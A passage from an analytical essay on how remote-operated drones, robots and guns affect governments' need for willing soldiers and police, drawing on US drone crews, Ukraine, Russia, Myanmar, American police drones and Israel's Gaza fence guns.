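To keep pilots from leaving, the Air Force offered them bonuses of up to $35,000 a year. In 2019 only 53% of the pilots who had trained solely on drones accepted, compared with 75% of those who had previously flown conventional aircraft. Sensor operators earned less and had better offers elsewhere. According to an Air Force document, contractors were offering experienced operators more than $100,000 a year. After the Air Force introduced extra pay and bonuses for sensor operators, the share who signed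 up again at the end of their first term rose from 42% in 2017 to 64% by May 2019. The groups were small, at 84 and 120 people, and GAO does not establish that the money caused the rise.

The crews also won some relief from their workload in 2015, when the Pentagon let the Air Force cut its patrols from 65 to 60. But the Pentagon also planned to raise the total number of patrols to 90 within four years by using the Army, special operations forces and contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

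Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major RPA Restructure Coming* reports that a team spent a month visiting drone bases and recommended opening new ones in less isolated places. The Air Force opened one in South Carolina and created a medal for drone personnel. In 2017 it promised each unit regular periods away from combat, but did not expect to fully deliver them until 2024. An official told Congress in 2018 that 57% of more than 140 planned improvements were complete. GAO found that an improvement could be counted as complete when one office had handed the task to another.

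The Air Force also looked for cheaper and more plentiful recruits. Basic training for a drone pilot cost about $65,000 in 2014, compared with $557,000 for the equivalent stage of conventional pilot training. The first enlisted pilots graduated in 2017, but they flew only the unarmed Global Hawk.

Contractors filled other gaps. About one in ten people analysing Air Force surveillance was a contractor or a civilian official, and by 2019 contractors provided 53% of the teaching at the main school for Reaper crews. Kels (2016), in *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?*, discusses reports that the Air Force had also hired companies to fly Reapers. Norton proposed going further, with government civilians launching the drone and flying it to its destination, and military crews taking over for combat. This would save money. It would also weaken the crews' bargaining position, because fewer of their tasks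 would require military personnel.

By December 2019 the Air Force had 1,768 drone pilots, about 400 more than six years earlier, and 64% of them had trained only to fly drones. That count is a poor guide to the size of the workforce in 2026 because it predates the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which ended one of the wars that had created demand for drone pilots.

### Crew members who spoke out

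None of these concessions gave the crews any say over whom they killed. A few people tried to influence that by going public.

Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator, left the Air Force in 2011, turning down a $109,000 bonus to stay. He later described watching through an infrared camera as a man bled to death, and said that his unit had given him a certificate attributing 1,626 deaths to its missions. He was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. In November 2015 he and three other veterans of the drone programme wrote to President Obama, arguing that killing innocent people fed hatred of the United States and helped groups such as Islamic State recruit.

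Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist secret documents about American drone strikes. One showed that during five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. In 2021, a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison.

Neither case clearly led to a change in policy. In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish an annual count of civilians killed in strikes outside war zones, but human rights groups and journalists had been demanding this for years. Trump revoked the requirement in 2019. The dissenters had some influence, because they gave the public information it would not otherwise have had, but the drones kept flying because other people could do the dissenters' jobs.

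Quiet refusals are harder to count because missions are secret and a pilot who doubts an order may be able to say that the view is unclear or that civilians are too close. Such a refusal could save lives without becoming public. It could also fail if the commander can send another aircraft, as the 2010 attack shows.

Contractors are civilians, so military law on war crimes and the use of force does not cover them in the same way as service members, and they can resign more easily. But they can also lose their jobs. After the 2010 attack, the Army's special operations command suggested that a contractor might avoid making a firm judgement for fear of liability or harm to the contract. The general who investigated found no evidence that this had happened.

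### Distance and the willingness to kill

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on distance and obedience in the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Each version of the experiment had 40 volunteers. When the victim was in another room and the volunteers heard only pounding on the wall, 65% went to the maximum shock. The share fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room and to 30% when the volunteer had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate.

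Distance from the person giving orders, by contrast, made volunteers less obedient. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about one in five volunteers gave the maximum shock. A drone crew is thousands of miles from the target but in constant contact with its own side, so both results suggest that it would be less likely to refuse orders than soldiers on a battlefield. Later critics have questioned whether all the volunteers believed the shocks were real.

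An experiment published in 2017 by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues came closer to remote killing. Volunteers operated a machine that they believed was killing ladybirds, and those operating it from a distance tried to kill more than those beside it. Killing an insect is a weak substitute for killing a person, but the result is consistent with Milgram's.

A drone's camera makes the physical distance less important. One member of a GAO discussion group said that fighter pilots drop their bombs and leave, while a drone crew may watch the target for 20 hours and then has to inspect the bodies. GAO also cites a 2018 study by Wayne Chappelle and other military researchers, which found that crews could be affected both by the people they targeted and by the soldiers they were protecting. The study selected its participants in a flawed way, so its results may not apply to all crews.

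Larger studies suggest that a minority of drone crew members suffer serious psychological harm. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, also led by Chappelle, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers gave a range of 10 to 18% for military personnel returning from deployment. In an earlier study of medical records, 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of conventional aircraft had similar rates of mental health problems after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and previous deployments.

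These findings are evidence against the idea that drone operators kill as casually as people playing a video game. But distress is a poor measure of willingness to refuse orders, because most of the people in these studies had kept doing the job, and some were distressed because they had obeyed.

Recruitment may also screen out people who would have refused. In 10 of GAO's 14 discussion groups in 2020, participants said that they or their colleagues had not understood at first that the job involved killing. An Air Force study from 2010 had recommended telling future sensor operators this before training, and predicted that some would then choose other work. Telling them early is fairer and would spare some of them harm, but it would also leave the Air Force with crews who had already agreed to kill.

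## Drone pilots in Ukraine and Myanmar

An American Reaper drone costs about $30 million, and training a new pilot for it takes about a year. The small attack drones that both armies fly in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars each, and Russia trains pilots for them in two months. Noah Smith expected cheap drones to free rulers from needing the public. Others think cheap drones give ordinary people a weapon that governments can't monopolize. The best evidence for that view comes from Myanmar, where rebels flew armed drones in large numbers before the army did. By contrast, the Russian and Ukrainian governments have built drone forces on a scale no country had tried before.

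### The size of the drone forces

In June 2024 Ukraine became the first country to give drones their own branch of the armed forces. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who entered the war as a volunteer, has commanded it since June 2025. The branch makes up 3% of the armed forces, according to ArmyInform (2026), the Ukrainian military's news agency. Brovdi told Reuters that it makes up 2.5% and causes a third of Russian losses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). If the armed forces have about 900,000 members, the branch has between 22,000 and 27,000.

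Brovdi reported that the branch killed or wounded 20,002 Russian soldiers in November 2026, up from 13,468 in September, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The monthly average for the year to June was about 8,500. All Ukrainian attack drones together caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

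Some of these claims conflict. In its article on the branch's anniversary, ArmyInform credits the branch with inflicting more than 33,000 casualties a month in spring 2026, but only a little over 100,000 in the whole year. The monthly figure probably covers every drone unit in the Ukrainian military.

Many of those units are outside Brovdi's branch. The branch accounted for about 13,000 of the 35,000 Russian soldiers hit by drones in December 2025, according to Illia Kabachynskyi of UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Most of the other hits presumably came from drone crews in ordinary brigades. The Land Forces now have their own "Drone Forces", according to the state news agency Ukrinform (2026). If crews outside the branch are about as productive as those inside it, Ukraine has roughly 65,000 people in drone units, or 7% of its armed forces.

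Russia's drone branch is larger. *Moscow's Three University Pipelines for Drone War*, by Maksym Panchokha, gives Ukrainian estimates of 80,000 people in January 2026 and 114,000 in early May. Russia's deputy defence minister said the ministry had trained 8,000 drone specialists in six months, according to Mironov (2026), in *Минобороны за полгода подготовило 8 тыс. специалистов по БПЛА*.

| Figure | Value | Who supplies it |
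|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone branch, share of the armed forces | 2.5–3% | Brovdi and the Ukrainian military |
| Share of Russian losses credited to it | About a third | Brovdi |
| Russian soldiers it hit in November 2026 | 20,002 | Brovdi |
| Russian drone branch, May 2026 | 114,000 people | Ukrainian military |
| Russian target for the end of 2026 | 165,000 people | Ukrainian military, describing Russian plans |
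| Drone specialists Russia trained, January to June 2026 | Just over 8,000 | Russian defence ministry |

Every number in the table comes from one of the two armies. Ukraine checks its hits in a battlefield computer system before counting them, but its commanders also want to impress allies and recruits. Infantry, minefields and artillery force enemy soldiers into the open, where a drone can hit them, so even if the claim of a third is accurate, it does not mean that 3% of an army can do a third of its work.

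### Recruitment and training

Russia fills its drone branch only with contract soldiers, according to RIA Novosti's *План по отбору в войска беспилотных систем выполнили на 98,7%* (2026). Many of the people it is trying to recruit are students, and Meduza (2026) reports that 47 of Russia's 50 top universities are advertising Defense Ministry contracts. A Ukrainian government agency cited by UNN (2026) says that college managers receive recruitment quotas.

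The offer is generous. A pilot gets a lump sum and 220,000 roubles a month (about $2,600), can take exams during service, and can sign up for as little as one year, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). The newspaper also reports that the army is not allowed to transfer these recruits to other kinds of unit. At recruitment events, former students describe their service by video link from the front. One told his classmates that "there's no catch", according to The Insider's *There’s no catch* (2026).

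dekoder's *Russland (zwangs-)rekrutiert Soldaten an Hochschulen* (2026), a translation of an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka, describes teachers pressing students in private conversations to sign army contracts. At a college in Voronezh, a dean told a compulsory assembly that the men in the room should be ashamed of themselves. Verstka warns that students cannot rely on the contracts' one-year limit and that many end up as cannon fodder. Vladimir Putin's 2022 mobilisation decree kept soldiers' contracts in force after their end dates, so new recruits have good reason to worry. Students can bargain with the army before they sign, but they have little means of enforcing the terms afterwards.

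Training starts with theory and a computer simulator. A 24-year-old pilot told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that in the final test, recruits have three minutes to fly three laps of a garage-sized space without touching the walls or columns, and that everybody passes.

By mid-November 2026 Russia had met 98.7% of its annual recruitment plan for the drone branch and 89.3% of its plan for contract soldiers overall, according to RIA Novosti, so drone jobs seem easier to fill than the rest. But the army has struggled to train people as fast as it signs them up. Panchokha compares the 8,000 people trained in the first half of the year with the roughly 34,400 that the branch needed. The branch still grew by 34,000 between January and May, which suggests that most of the newcomers were already soldiers. Espreso (2026), a Ukrainian broadcaster, reports that Russia covers its shortage of operators with people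 from other units.

A mass refusal would give pilots much more leverage than a single one, if they could ever organise it. The army can replace one pilot in two months, but at the pace of early 2026 it would need about seven years to train 114,000 people. Not all of those people are pilots, so replacing only the pilots would take less time.

Ukraine drafts men from the age of 25, but its brigades also recruit directly, and volunteers can often choose their unit and job. Flying drones is a popular choice. By September 2026 Ukraine was recruiting for its second new drone brigade of the year (Stanovych, 2026, *Second drone brigade in two months*). The drone branch aims to reach 5% of the armed forces (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*). Recruits get about seven weeks of basic military training, then a specialist course that usually takes weeks rather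 than months.

### Crews, drones and distance

Most small attack drones need a pilot to steer them remotely for the whole flight. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies one drone at a time. Other crew members prepare the next drone, navigate, or watch the area through a second drone, so a team of three or four may have only one or two drones in the air.

Brovdi's branch, which has about 25,000 members, flew 1.65 million missions in its first year under him, or slightly more than one a week per member. The average is low because the branch also includes engineers, programmers, analysts, and operators of ground robots that deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

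Software has begun to raise the number of machines per operator. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three at a time. The operation took three people instead of nine, which is still one person per drone. Swarmer had tested groups of 25, which would save far more labour if they worked reliably in combat.

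Even without swarms, drones let relatively few people inflict many casualties. Brovdi's "Standard-10" sets each strike crew a target of killing or wounding ten enemy soldiers a month, and Ukraine's defence ministry wants to inflict 50,000 casualties a month. Five thousand crews could do that if they all met the standard. With four people per crew, that would take 20,000 people, or about 2% of the armed forces.

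Distance has protected these crews much less than it protects Americans flying drones from Nevada. Pilots of short-range drones usually work from dugouts or cellars several kilometres behind the forward infantry. Both armies hunt them, partly because experienced pilots are hard to replace. In January 2026 Brovdi set out a plan to move Ukrainian personnel farther from direct combat and expand long-range strikes, according to UNITED24 Media. One of his reasons was that he did not expect mobilisation to provide enough people.

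### Why infantry are still scarce

Ukraine's drone crews have not ended its shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that frontline units often have 50 to 60% of the people they should have. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000.

If 12 people could hold each 5 kilometres of a 1,200-kilometre front, Ukraine would need fewer than 3,000 soldiers in its most forward positions at any moment. It has about 900,000 people in its armed forces and still cannot staff the front properly. The forward soldiers would need food, ammunition and relief, and the army would have to replace the dead and wounded. Many of the remaining soldiers run the artillery, air defence, workshops, hospitals and training centres. Infantry in the forward positions are a small part of the army, but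 they do the job that people most want to avoid.

Drones have made the shortage of infantry worse. A soldier walking to a position may be watched the whole way, and a drone can follow him into a trench. Drones let a few people defend a long front, but they also raise the number of casualties the enemy has to replace. Brovdi said that when a Russian battalion runs out of infantry, commanders "throw desk officers to the front", according to The Kyiv Independent. Drone units also compete with the infantry for volunteers, since anyone who can choose has an obvious reason to prefer flying drones. The army still needs infantry to take prisoners and hold ground.

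So far, neither army has used drones to become smaller. Putin's September 2026 decree was the fourth that year to increase the size of the Russian military, according to *Putin signs latest decree increasing Russian military staff* (Farrell, 2026). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia plans to train a million drone specialists by 2030 and is adding drone units to every service on the principle of a "mass army". The Russian military seems to be employing as many people as before, or more, but in different jobs.

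The effect of drones on Ukraine's need for soldiers is less clear. Without drones, Ukraine would have needed far more infantry to hold the same front, and it could not have found them. Drones have therefore saved labour, but the war has used up the saving because Russia has drones too. A government using drones against unarmed citizens would not face opposing drones, so the war is weak evidence of how many people such a government would need.

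### What soldiers can still demand

About 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave in January 2026, and about two million men were evading mobilisation, according to the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. They have no union or common programme, and many are simply afraid, but so many refusals limit what the government can do.

Ukraine has responded with both force and concessions. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25, but resisted American pressure to lower it to 18. The following year it offered men aged 18 to 24 one million hryvnias (about $24,000) to volunteer for a year. It also let first-time absentees return without punishment. In 2024 parliament removed a 36-month limit on service from a new mobilisation law, but in June 2026 Fedorov announced a "gradual discharge" of the soldiers who had served longest, according to a headline at UNN.

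Ukrainian citizens also won a broader political victory in July 2025. Thousands protested, despite martial law, against a measure that stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Parliament reversed it nine days after President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it. The government's need for loyal soldiers may have contributed to the reversal, but the European Union was also threatening to withhold money.

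Russia has mainly used money to attract recruits. Its call-up of 300,000 men in 2022 drove hundreds of thousands of people abroad, and the government then relied on volunteers for years. Kent (2026), in *Russia’s overwhelming manpower advantage against Ukraine is starting to wane*, reports that by June 2026 advertisements were offering recruits bonuses of $80,000, more than four times the average annual salary, or $140,000 in debt relief. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts* cites Western intelligence that Russia was losing 6,000 more people a month than it recruited.

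The government may be running out of men willing to enlist for what it can afford to pay. In September 2026 Farrell described a new mobilisation as looming. In October Brovdi attributed a jump in Russian casualties to a covert mobilisation, according to NV's *Ukrainian drone force logs 40% surge in Russian casualties in October*.

Drones have not yet freed the Ukrainian or Russian government from the need to bargain with its people. The results of that bargaining depend heavily on each country's institutions. Ukrainians have won changes in the law and can argue about conscription in public. Russians have won money and a few years without another open call-up, but no greater say over the war.

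### A voice for the drone units

Ukraine's drone units have gained influence over how the army fights and what it buys. Brovdi publishes daily results and gives interviews to the foreign press. Fedorov ran a programme supplying the army with drones before he became defence minister in January 2026. The government awards units points for confirmed hits, and the units can spend them on equipment they choose. When Ukraine set up a new command for long-range strikes in December 2026, it left the drone branch intact, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026).

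Commanders hold most of this influence. They can use it to get pilots better equipment and more recruits, possibly leaving the infantry worse off, but the pilots do not appear to have made collective demands about pay, leave or discharge. Pilots have less reason to make such demands than the infantry, whose work is more dangerous.

Russia's pilots have no figure like Brovdi. Colonel General Denis Lyamin leads their branch, and most of its known brigades are attached to a regional military district, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). That structure makes it harder for the branch to become a political force, which may suit Vladimir Putin, who faced an armed mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in 2023.

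### Drones against Myanmar's army

After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, citizens first resisted with mass protests and a strike. Hundreds of thousands of doctors, teachers, railway workers and other public employees stopped work. The strike crippled hospitals, schools and banks, but few army units changed sides, and the army shot protesters and stayed in power.

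Many young people then took up arms. Some trained with ethnic armies that had been fighting the government in the borderlands for decades. Guns were scarce and expensive. *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones*, a Radio Free Asia column by David Hutt, prices a second-hand assault rifle at $3,000. A long-range armed drone cost the rebels about $1,500.

The first drone teams bought camera drones and crop-spraying drones, or built their own from imported parts. Students and engineers learned from online videos, 3D-printed components and made bombs in small workshops. The operators belonged to the public whose cause they were fighting for, so citizens gained leverage as the operators did.

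In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies, joined by newer resistance groups, attacked army posts across northern Shan State in Myanmar. They used drones to bomb hilltop positions that they would have lost many fighters trying to storm. In August 2024 the rebels captured Lashio, the first of the army's regional headquarters to fall. Earlier that year the resistance had sent about 30 drones to attack the capital, Naypyidaw. The army reported no damage, but the attack showed that drones could reach its generals.

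The ethnic armies also had captured artillery and thousands of experienced infantry, so drones alone did not win these battles. Hutt makes the more modest claim that the army would arguably have won sooner if the rebels had lacked drones. This seems likely, since they had few other ways to attack from the air.

### Supply, money and jamming

Hutt draws on a 1945 essay by George Orwell. Like Smith, Orwell thought that guns such as the musket had strengthened ordinary people, whereas tanks and nuclear bombs strengthened states. Hutt likens drones to the musket and writes that a state cannot monopolise drones. But Myanmar's army could do without a monopoly as long as it had more drones than its opponents and a way to stop theirs.

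The army had far more money. It paid $400 million for six Russian fighter jets, enough to buy about 267,000 drones at the price the resistance paid. The resistance relied on donations from home and abroad, as well as bonds, lotteries and local taxes. Once the generals took small drones seriously, they could easily outspend it. By early 2025 the army was using drones to drop mortar bombs and to guide artillery and air strikes, according to a report by the news agency AFP, quoted by Hutt.

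Jamming also helped the army once it installed Chinese-made equipment at its bases. The rebels could change frequencies or buy their own jammers, but each countermeasure cost money and required more imported parts.

Most of those parts came from China, which had the greatest control over supply. It tightened its export rules for drones in 2023 and 2024. In late 2024 it closed border crossings into rebel territory, and it kept selling weapons to the army. It also pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting. The group that held Lashio gave the city back to the army in April 2025 after Chinese mediation.

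The army also needed more people. In February 2024, after its first big defeats, it began to enforce a conscription law covering men aged 18 to 35, and planned to call up about 60,000 people a year. Many young people fled the country or joined the resistance. But the draft gave the army enough infantry to follow up its air and drone attacks, and the generals made no political concessions in return.

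By late 2025 Myanmar's army had recaptured several towns on the main road to China. It then held an election, which its allied party won in January 2026, but no voting took place in about a fifth of the country's townships. The army had the initiative at the start of 2026, but the resistance and the ethnic armies still controlled large areas, including most of Rakhine State in the west.

For about two years, drones gave citizens power that their labour strikes had failed to win. The advantage shrank as the army bought drones and jammers, but it did not disappear, because the rebels kept flying drones and the army had to keep defending against them. Hutt speculates that generals in neighbouring Thailand may now expect more resistance to another coup. Drones may make seizing power riskier even if they cannot overthrow a government.

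The weakness of citizens' drones in Myanmar was that they depended on a foreign supplier that preferred the other side. Ukraine's drones also contain many Chinese parts, but Ukraine has a state budget, its own factories and allies who can pay for alternatives.

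## Police drones, remote guards and remote-controlled guns

Myanmar's rebels could fight back with drones, but most people who confront their own government's police are unarmed. Their best protection has often been that the men sent against them were reluctant to use force, as in Petrograd in 1917. How much this reluctance protects them depends on how many people the government needs and where it recruits them, and remote operation can change both. American police now fly drones to emergency calls, companies sell robot patrols, and Israel has kept remote-controlled machine guns on its fence with Gaza since 2008.

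### Drones sent to emergency calls

In Arlington, Texas, a police drone can reach an emergency before a patrol car does. Pilots in the police department's crime centre launch it from one of two docks, according to The Dallas Express. American police call this kind of programme "drone as first responder". In the more automated programmes, the pilot chooses the destination and software flies the drone there. The pilot then points the camera and passes information to the officers on their way. The work is supervisory control with short spells of teleoperation, as in an automated container yard.

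A pilot normally has to keep a drone in sight, so a department that wants to fly one across a city from a desk needs a waiver from the FAA. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that the FAA granted 976 of these waivers between 2018, when the first programme began, and April 2025. The FAA then simplified the process and granted more than that in the next ten months. Departments can fly up to 200 feet above the ground, or up to 400 feet with equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft, according to Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026). A general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight was still a proposal in August 2026, according to Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026).

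Many departments with a waiver have not started a programme, and those that have may not fly much. Orlando's police deployed drones just over 900 times between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). That is three or four flights a day, which one pilot on duty could probably handle.

### Four drones and one pilot

In September 2025 the FAA let one pilot in Las Vegas oversee up to four drones at once. It created a simpler process for such approvals in March 2026, and 12 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, received approval. Player and Stoltz, in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, call staffing the main obstacle to larger programmes. They work for Skydio, which makes the drones and has an interest in selling more of them per pilot.

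The police in St. Petersburg, Florida, have 14 drones, according to Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026). Keeping all 14 in the air around the clock would take about 59 pilots if each flew one drone, but only 17 if each flew four. No city needs nearly that much flying, so having each pilot fly four drones would save a few salaries.

A pilot with four drones cannot follow four emergencies at once, because the pilot can switch between drones but steers only one at a time. In Skydio's examples for police work, a second drone relieves one whose battery is running low, or leaves for a new call while the first flies itself home. Flying four at once is more realistic for preset patrols of a fixed site, where nothing happens most of the time.

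Drones still leave the physical work to officers. In an example from the FAA's *Eyes in the Sky*, a New York police drone located intruders and officers took them into custody. A drone may save a patrol car a trip by showing that a noisy party has ended, and many flights are for minor matters like this. But an officer still makes each arrest and can decide not to.

American police have occasionally used remote machines to apply force. In 2016 officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The same year, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for a drone that could carry one. Nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned and the company paused the project. In both 2022 cases, the resistance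 came before anyone had to refuse an order. The protesters in San Francisco had influence because they could vote out the legislators, and that influence does not depend on how many police officers the city needs.

### Guard robots

The United States has over a million private security guards, more than it has police officers. Much of a guard's work is watching and reporting, which a robot with a camera can partly do.

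Knightscope, a Californian company, leases a wheeled robot that patrols car parks and shopping centres. In 2023 New York's police leased one for about $9 an hour to patrol the Times Square subway station at night, and Mayor Eric Adams pointed out that this was below the minimum wage. But officers had to accompany the robot, which could not climb stairs. The city stopped using it after about five months.

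Other companies depend more on remote staff. Cobalt, also Californian, built robots that patrol offices by themselves and alert a remote guard when they find an open door or an unexpected person. The guard can speak to the person through a screen on the robot. Asylon runs patrols by drones and four-legged robots from a control room in Pennsylvania. Neither company appears to have published how much it pays its remote guards or how many robots each guard watches.

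A typical American guard earns about $18 an hour. If a remote guard earned the same and watched ten robots (an invented ratio), the guard's pay would come to $1.80 an hour per robot, so moving the job abroad would save little. Low wages matter more when a person does most of the watching. Private guarding has already crossed borders, at least where the guard only has to watch and speak. In 2021 Vice described a Seattle company, Live Eye, that recruited people in India to watch cameras in American convenience stores and speak to the people inside through loudspeakers.

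### The guns on the Gaza fence

The Israeli army calls its remote-controlled guns Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-fires". PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation with the Washington Post, describes towers along the barrier topped with machine guns and sensors. When a sensor detects somebody, a soldier in a control room looks at the picture and can open fire. According to The National, in 2010 an officer had to authorise the shot, and the operator heard it through microphones on the tower.

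At the time, all the operators were women aged 19 or 20. The army was short of men for its combat units, and retired general Shlomo Brom explained that young women could do this work without breaking the taboo on risking their lives. The army admitted that declining recruitment and a public less ready to accept combat deaths had contributed to its demand for remote weapons. Israelis' reluctance to fight had limited what the army could ask of them, and remote control loosened that limit.

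The army does not appear to have published the number of operators, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of guns. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) estimates that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border. This fits the range of the heaviest gun, which reaches 2,000 metres in each direction and so covers four of the barrier's 65 kilometres. PBS describes much closer spacing, with a tower every few hundred yards. The table shows how many soldiers each arrangement would need around the clock if they worked 40-hour weeks.

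| Guns | One soldier per gun | One soldier for every four guns |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | About 70 | About 20 |
| 160 (one every 400 metres) | About 670 | About 170 |

Conscripts work longer hours, so the real figures could be lower. The estimates also leave out the officers who authorise fire, the technicians, and the troops who respond when somebody gets through. Even so, a few hundred people at most could keep guns trained on a strip of land next to more than two million people.

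The operators seem to have refused rarely, if at all. The National cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that no woman had failed to shoot when the job required it. One operator said that "not everyone wants this job", so some who would have refused may have avoided the post. Distance may also have made it easier to fire, as it made it easier to obey in Milgram's experiments. The operators were also unlikely to recognise a cousin or neighbour across the fence, whereas soldiers facing a crowd of their fellow citizens might recognise one.

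Rotem Horowitz, who monitored the cameras for two years, told PBS that soldiers had to see a weapon clearly before acting against someone, and that they usually fired near people to scare them away. Outsiders could not check how closely operators followed these rules. The army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed. Israeli media put the number at several dozen by 2010.

### 7 October 2023

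Israel came to believe that it needed fewer soldiers beside the barrier because of its cameras, sensors and guns. Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* describes a gradual withdrawal of troops from the area. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas snipers shot out cameras and more than 100 drones attacked the watchtowers. Fighters broke through the barrier in about 30 places, and the attack killed around 1,200 people. Israeli officials partly blamed over-reliance on the remote-controlled barrier, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*.

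It is unclear how many guns the attackers disabled. PBS verified videos of attacks on at least two gun towers but could not determine the damage. A gun near Kissufim did fire on approaching fighters. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the fence administration, told PBS that the whole area depended on one control system and that the attackers cut it.

Colleagues at the Yiftach outpost told a lookout named Isabella Sanger that all five remote-controlled guns were down. She knew the old system well, tested the guns anyway and found one that worked. She used it to kill attackers who were escaping in a stolen army vehicle, according to Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*. A hurriedly trained substitute might have believed the report, so experience gives even gun operators some protection against replacement.

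Tirza also said the designers meant the barrier to stop a few intruders at a time. A small staff was enough on ordinary days, much as Waymo's assistants were until the San Francisco power outage. When hundreds of people attacked at once, Israel needed the soldiers it had moved elsewhere.

The operators also still worked close to danger, despite the remote control. One of their control rooms was at Nahal Oz, a base within a kilometre of the border and visible from Gaza. An army inquiry found that 162 soldiers were there that morning, about half the usual weekday number, and that a single sentry guarded the base. Attackers killed 53 of the soldiers, including 16 lookouts, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. The Times of Israel reported that a soldier's father told a civilian inquiry the lookouts had no weapons or combat training.

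Maya Dasiatnik, a lookout who served at Nahal Oz, said that before the attack she and dozens of others had repeatedly reported people studying the fence with maps and large armed groups holding exercises. An army inquiry confirmed that lookouts' warnings reached the division's commanders, who did not interpret the activity as preparation for an attack, according to Israel National News. Although the system depended on the lookouts, they had no way to make senior officers take their warnings seriously.

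Their families had more of a voice. Parents of the dead and captured lookouts campaigned for answers and testified in public. JNS later reported that the army would arm lookouts and move their bases farther from the border. The army had strong military reasons to do this anyway, so the families may not have caused the change. But Israeli politicians had to face these parents, which they would not have had to do if the operators had been hired abroad.

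The army kept using remote-controlled guns after they failed in 2023. In 2024 it was preparing to install dozens at settlement entrances and other points in the West Bank, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. By June 2026 it had also mounted machine guns on cranes inside Gaza. A Palestinian rights group counted 23 sites, and Unicef said a shot from one of the cranes had hit a 12-year-old girl in her tent, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel*. Mohanna and Bigot (2026) report in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* that residents avoid rooftops and open ground because of the guns. The 2023 failure is therefore weak evidence of how well such weapons control people who have no drones or snipers.

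### Bahrain's foreign recruits

Israel's operators were Israeli citizens, whereas Bahrain, a small island monarchy in the Gulf, has long hired foreigners to police its people. Its ruling family is Sunni, but most of its citizens are Shia. The security forces largely excluded Shia and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria.

In February 2011, crowds in Bahrain began demanding political reform. The largest marches drew 100,000 people or more, from a citizen population of about 570,000. In July, Al Jazeera reported that Bahrain had responded by bringing in at least 2,500 former Pakistani servicemen, enlarging its national guard and riot police by as much as half. Estimates of the total number of Pakistanis in its security forces reach about 10,000, but the government does not appear to have published a figure.

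In the recruitment model, a ruler can find enough enforcers much more easily by recruiting abroad. To find 2,500 extra enforcers at home, Bahrain would have needed about one in 230 of its citizens, counting children and the Shia it did not trust. In Pakistan, it needed roughly one person in 70,000.

The forces stayed loyal. A policeman named Ali al-Ghanmi publicly joined the protesters and went to prison, but no unit followed him. The political scientists Zoltan Barany and Laurence Louër stress that the monarchy kept the forces loyal by recruiting Sunnis, many of them foreign, and keeping Shia out. Their explanation fits the broader research on defection, but Bahrain is a poor test of whether hiring foreigners kept the forces loyal, because Bahraini Sunnis in the army stayed loyal too and Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 troops in March.

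Older cases are mixed on whether foreign guards are more loyal than local ones. Many of Louis XVI's French Guards joined the crowd that stormed the Bastille in 1789, while his Swiss Guards died defending his palace three years later. But the Mamluks, foreign-born slave soldiers who served the sultans of Egypt, seized power there in 1250.

Bahrain had to house its foreign recruits as well as pay them, and it gave many foreign Sunnis citizenship, which Shia saw as an attempt to outnumber them. Unemployed young Shia men saw foreigners take police jobs that were closed to them, so the policy increased the anger it was supposed to contain. During the unrest, some protesters attacked South Asian migrants, including people with no connection to the police. In November 2011, an independent commission appointed by the king recommended that the security forces recruit from all of Bahrain's communities.

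### Hiring force without the journey

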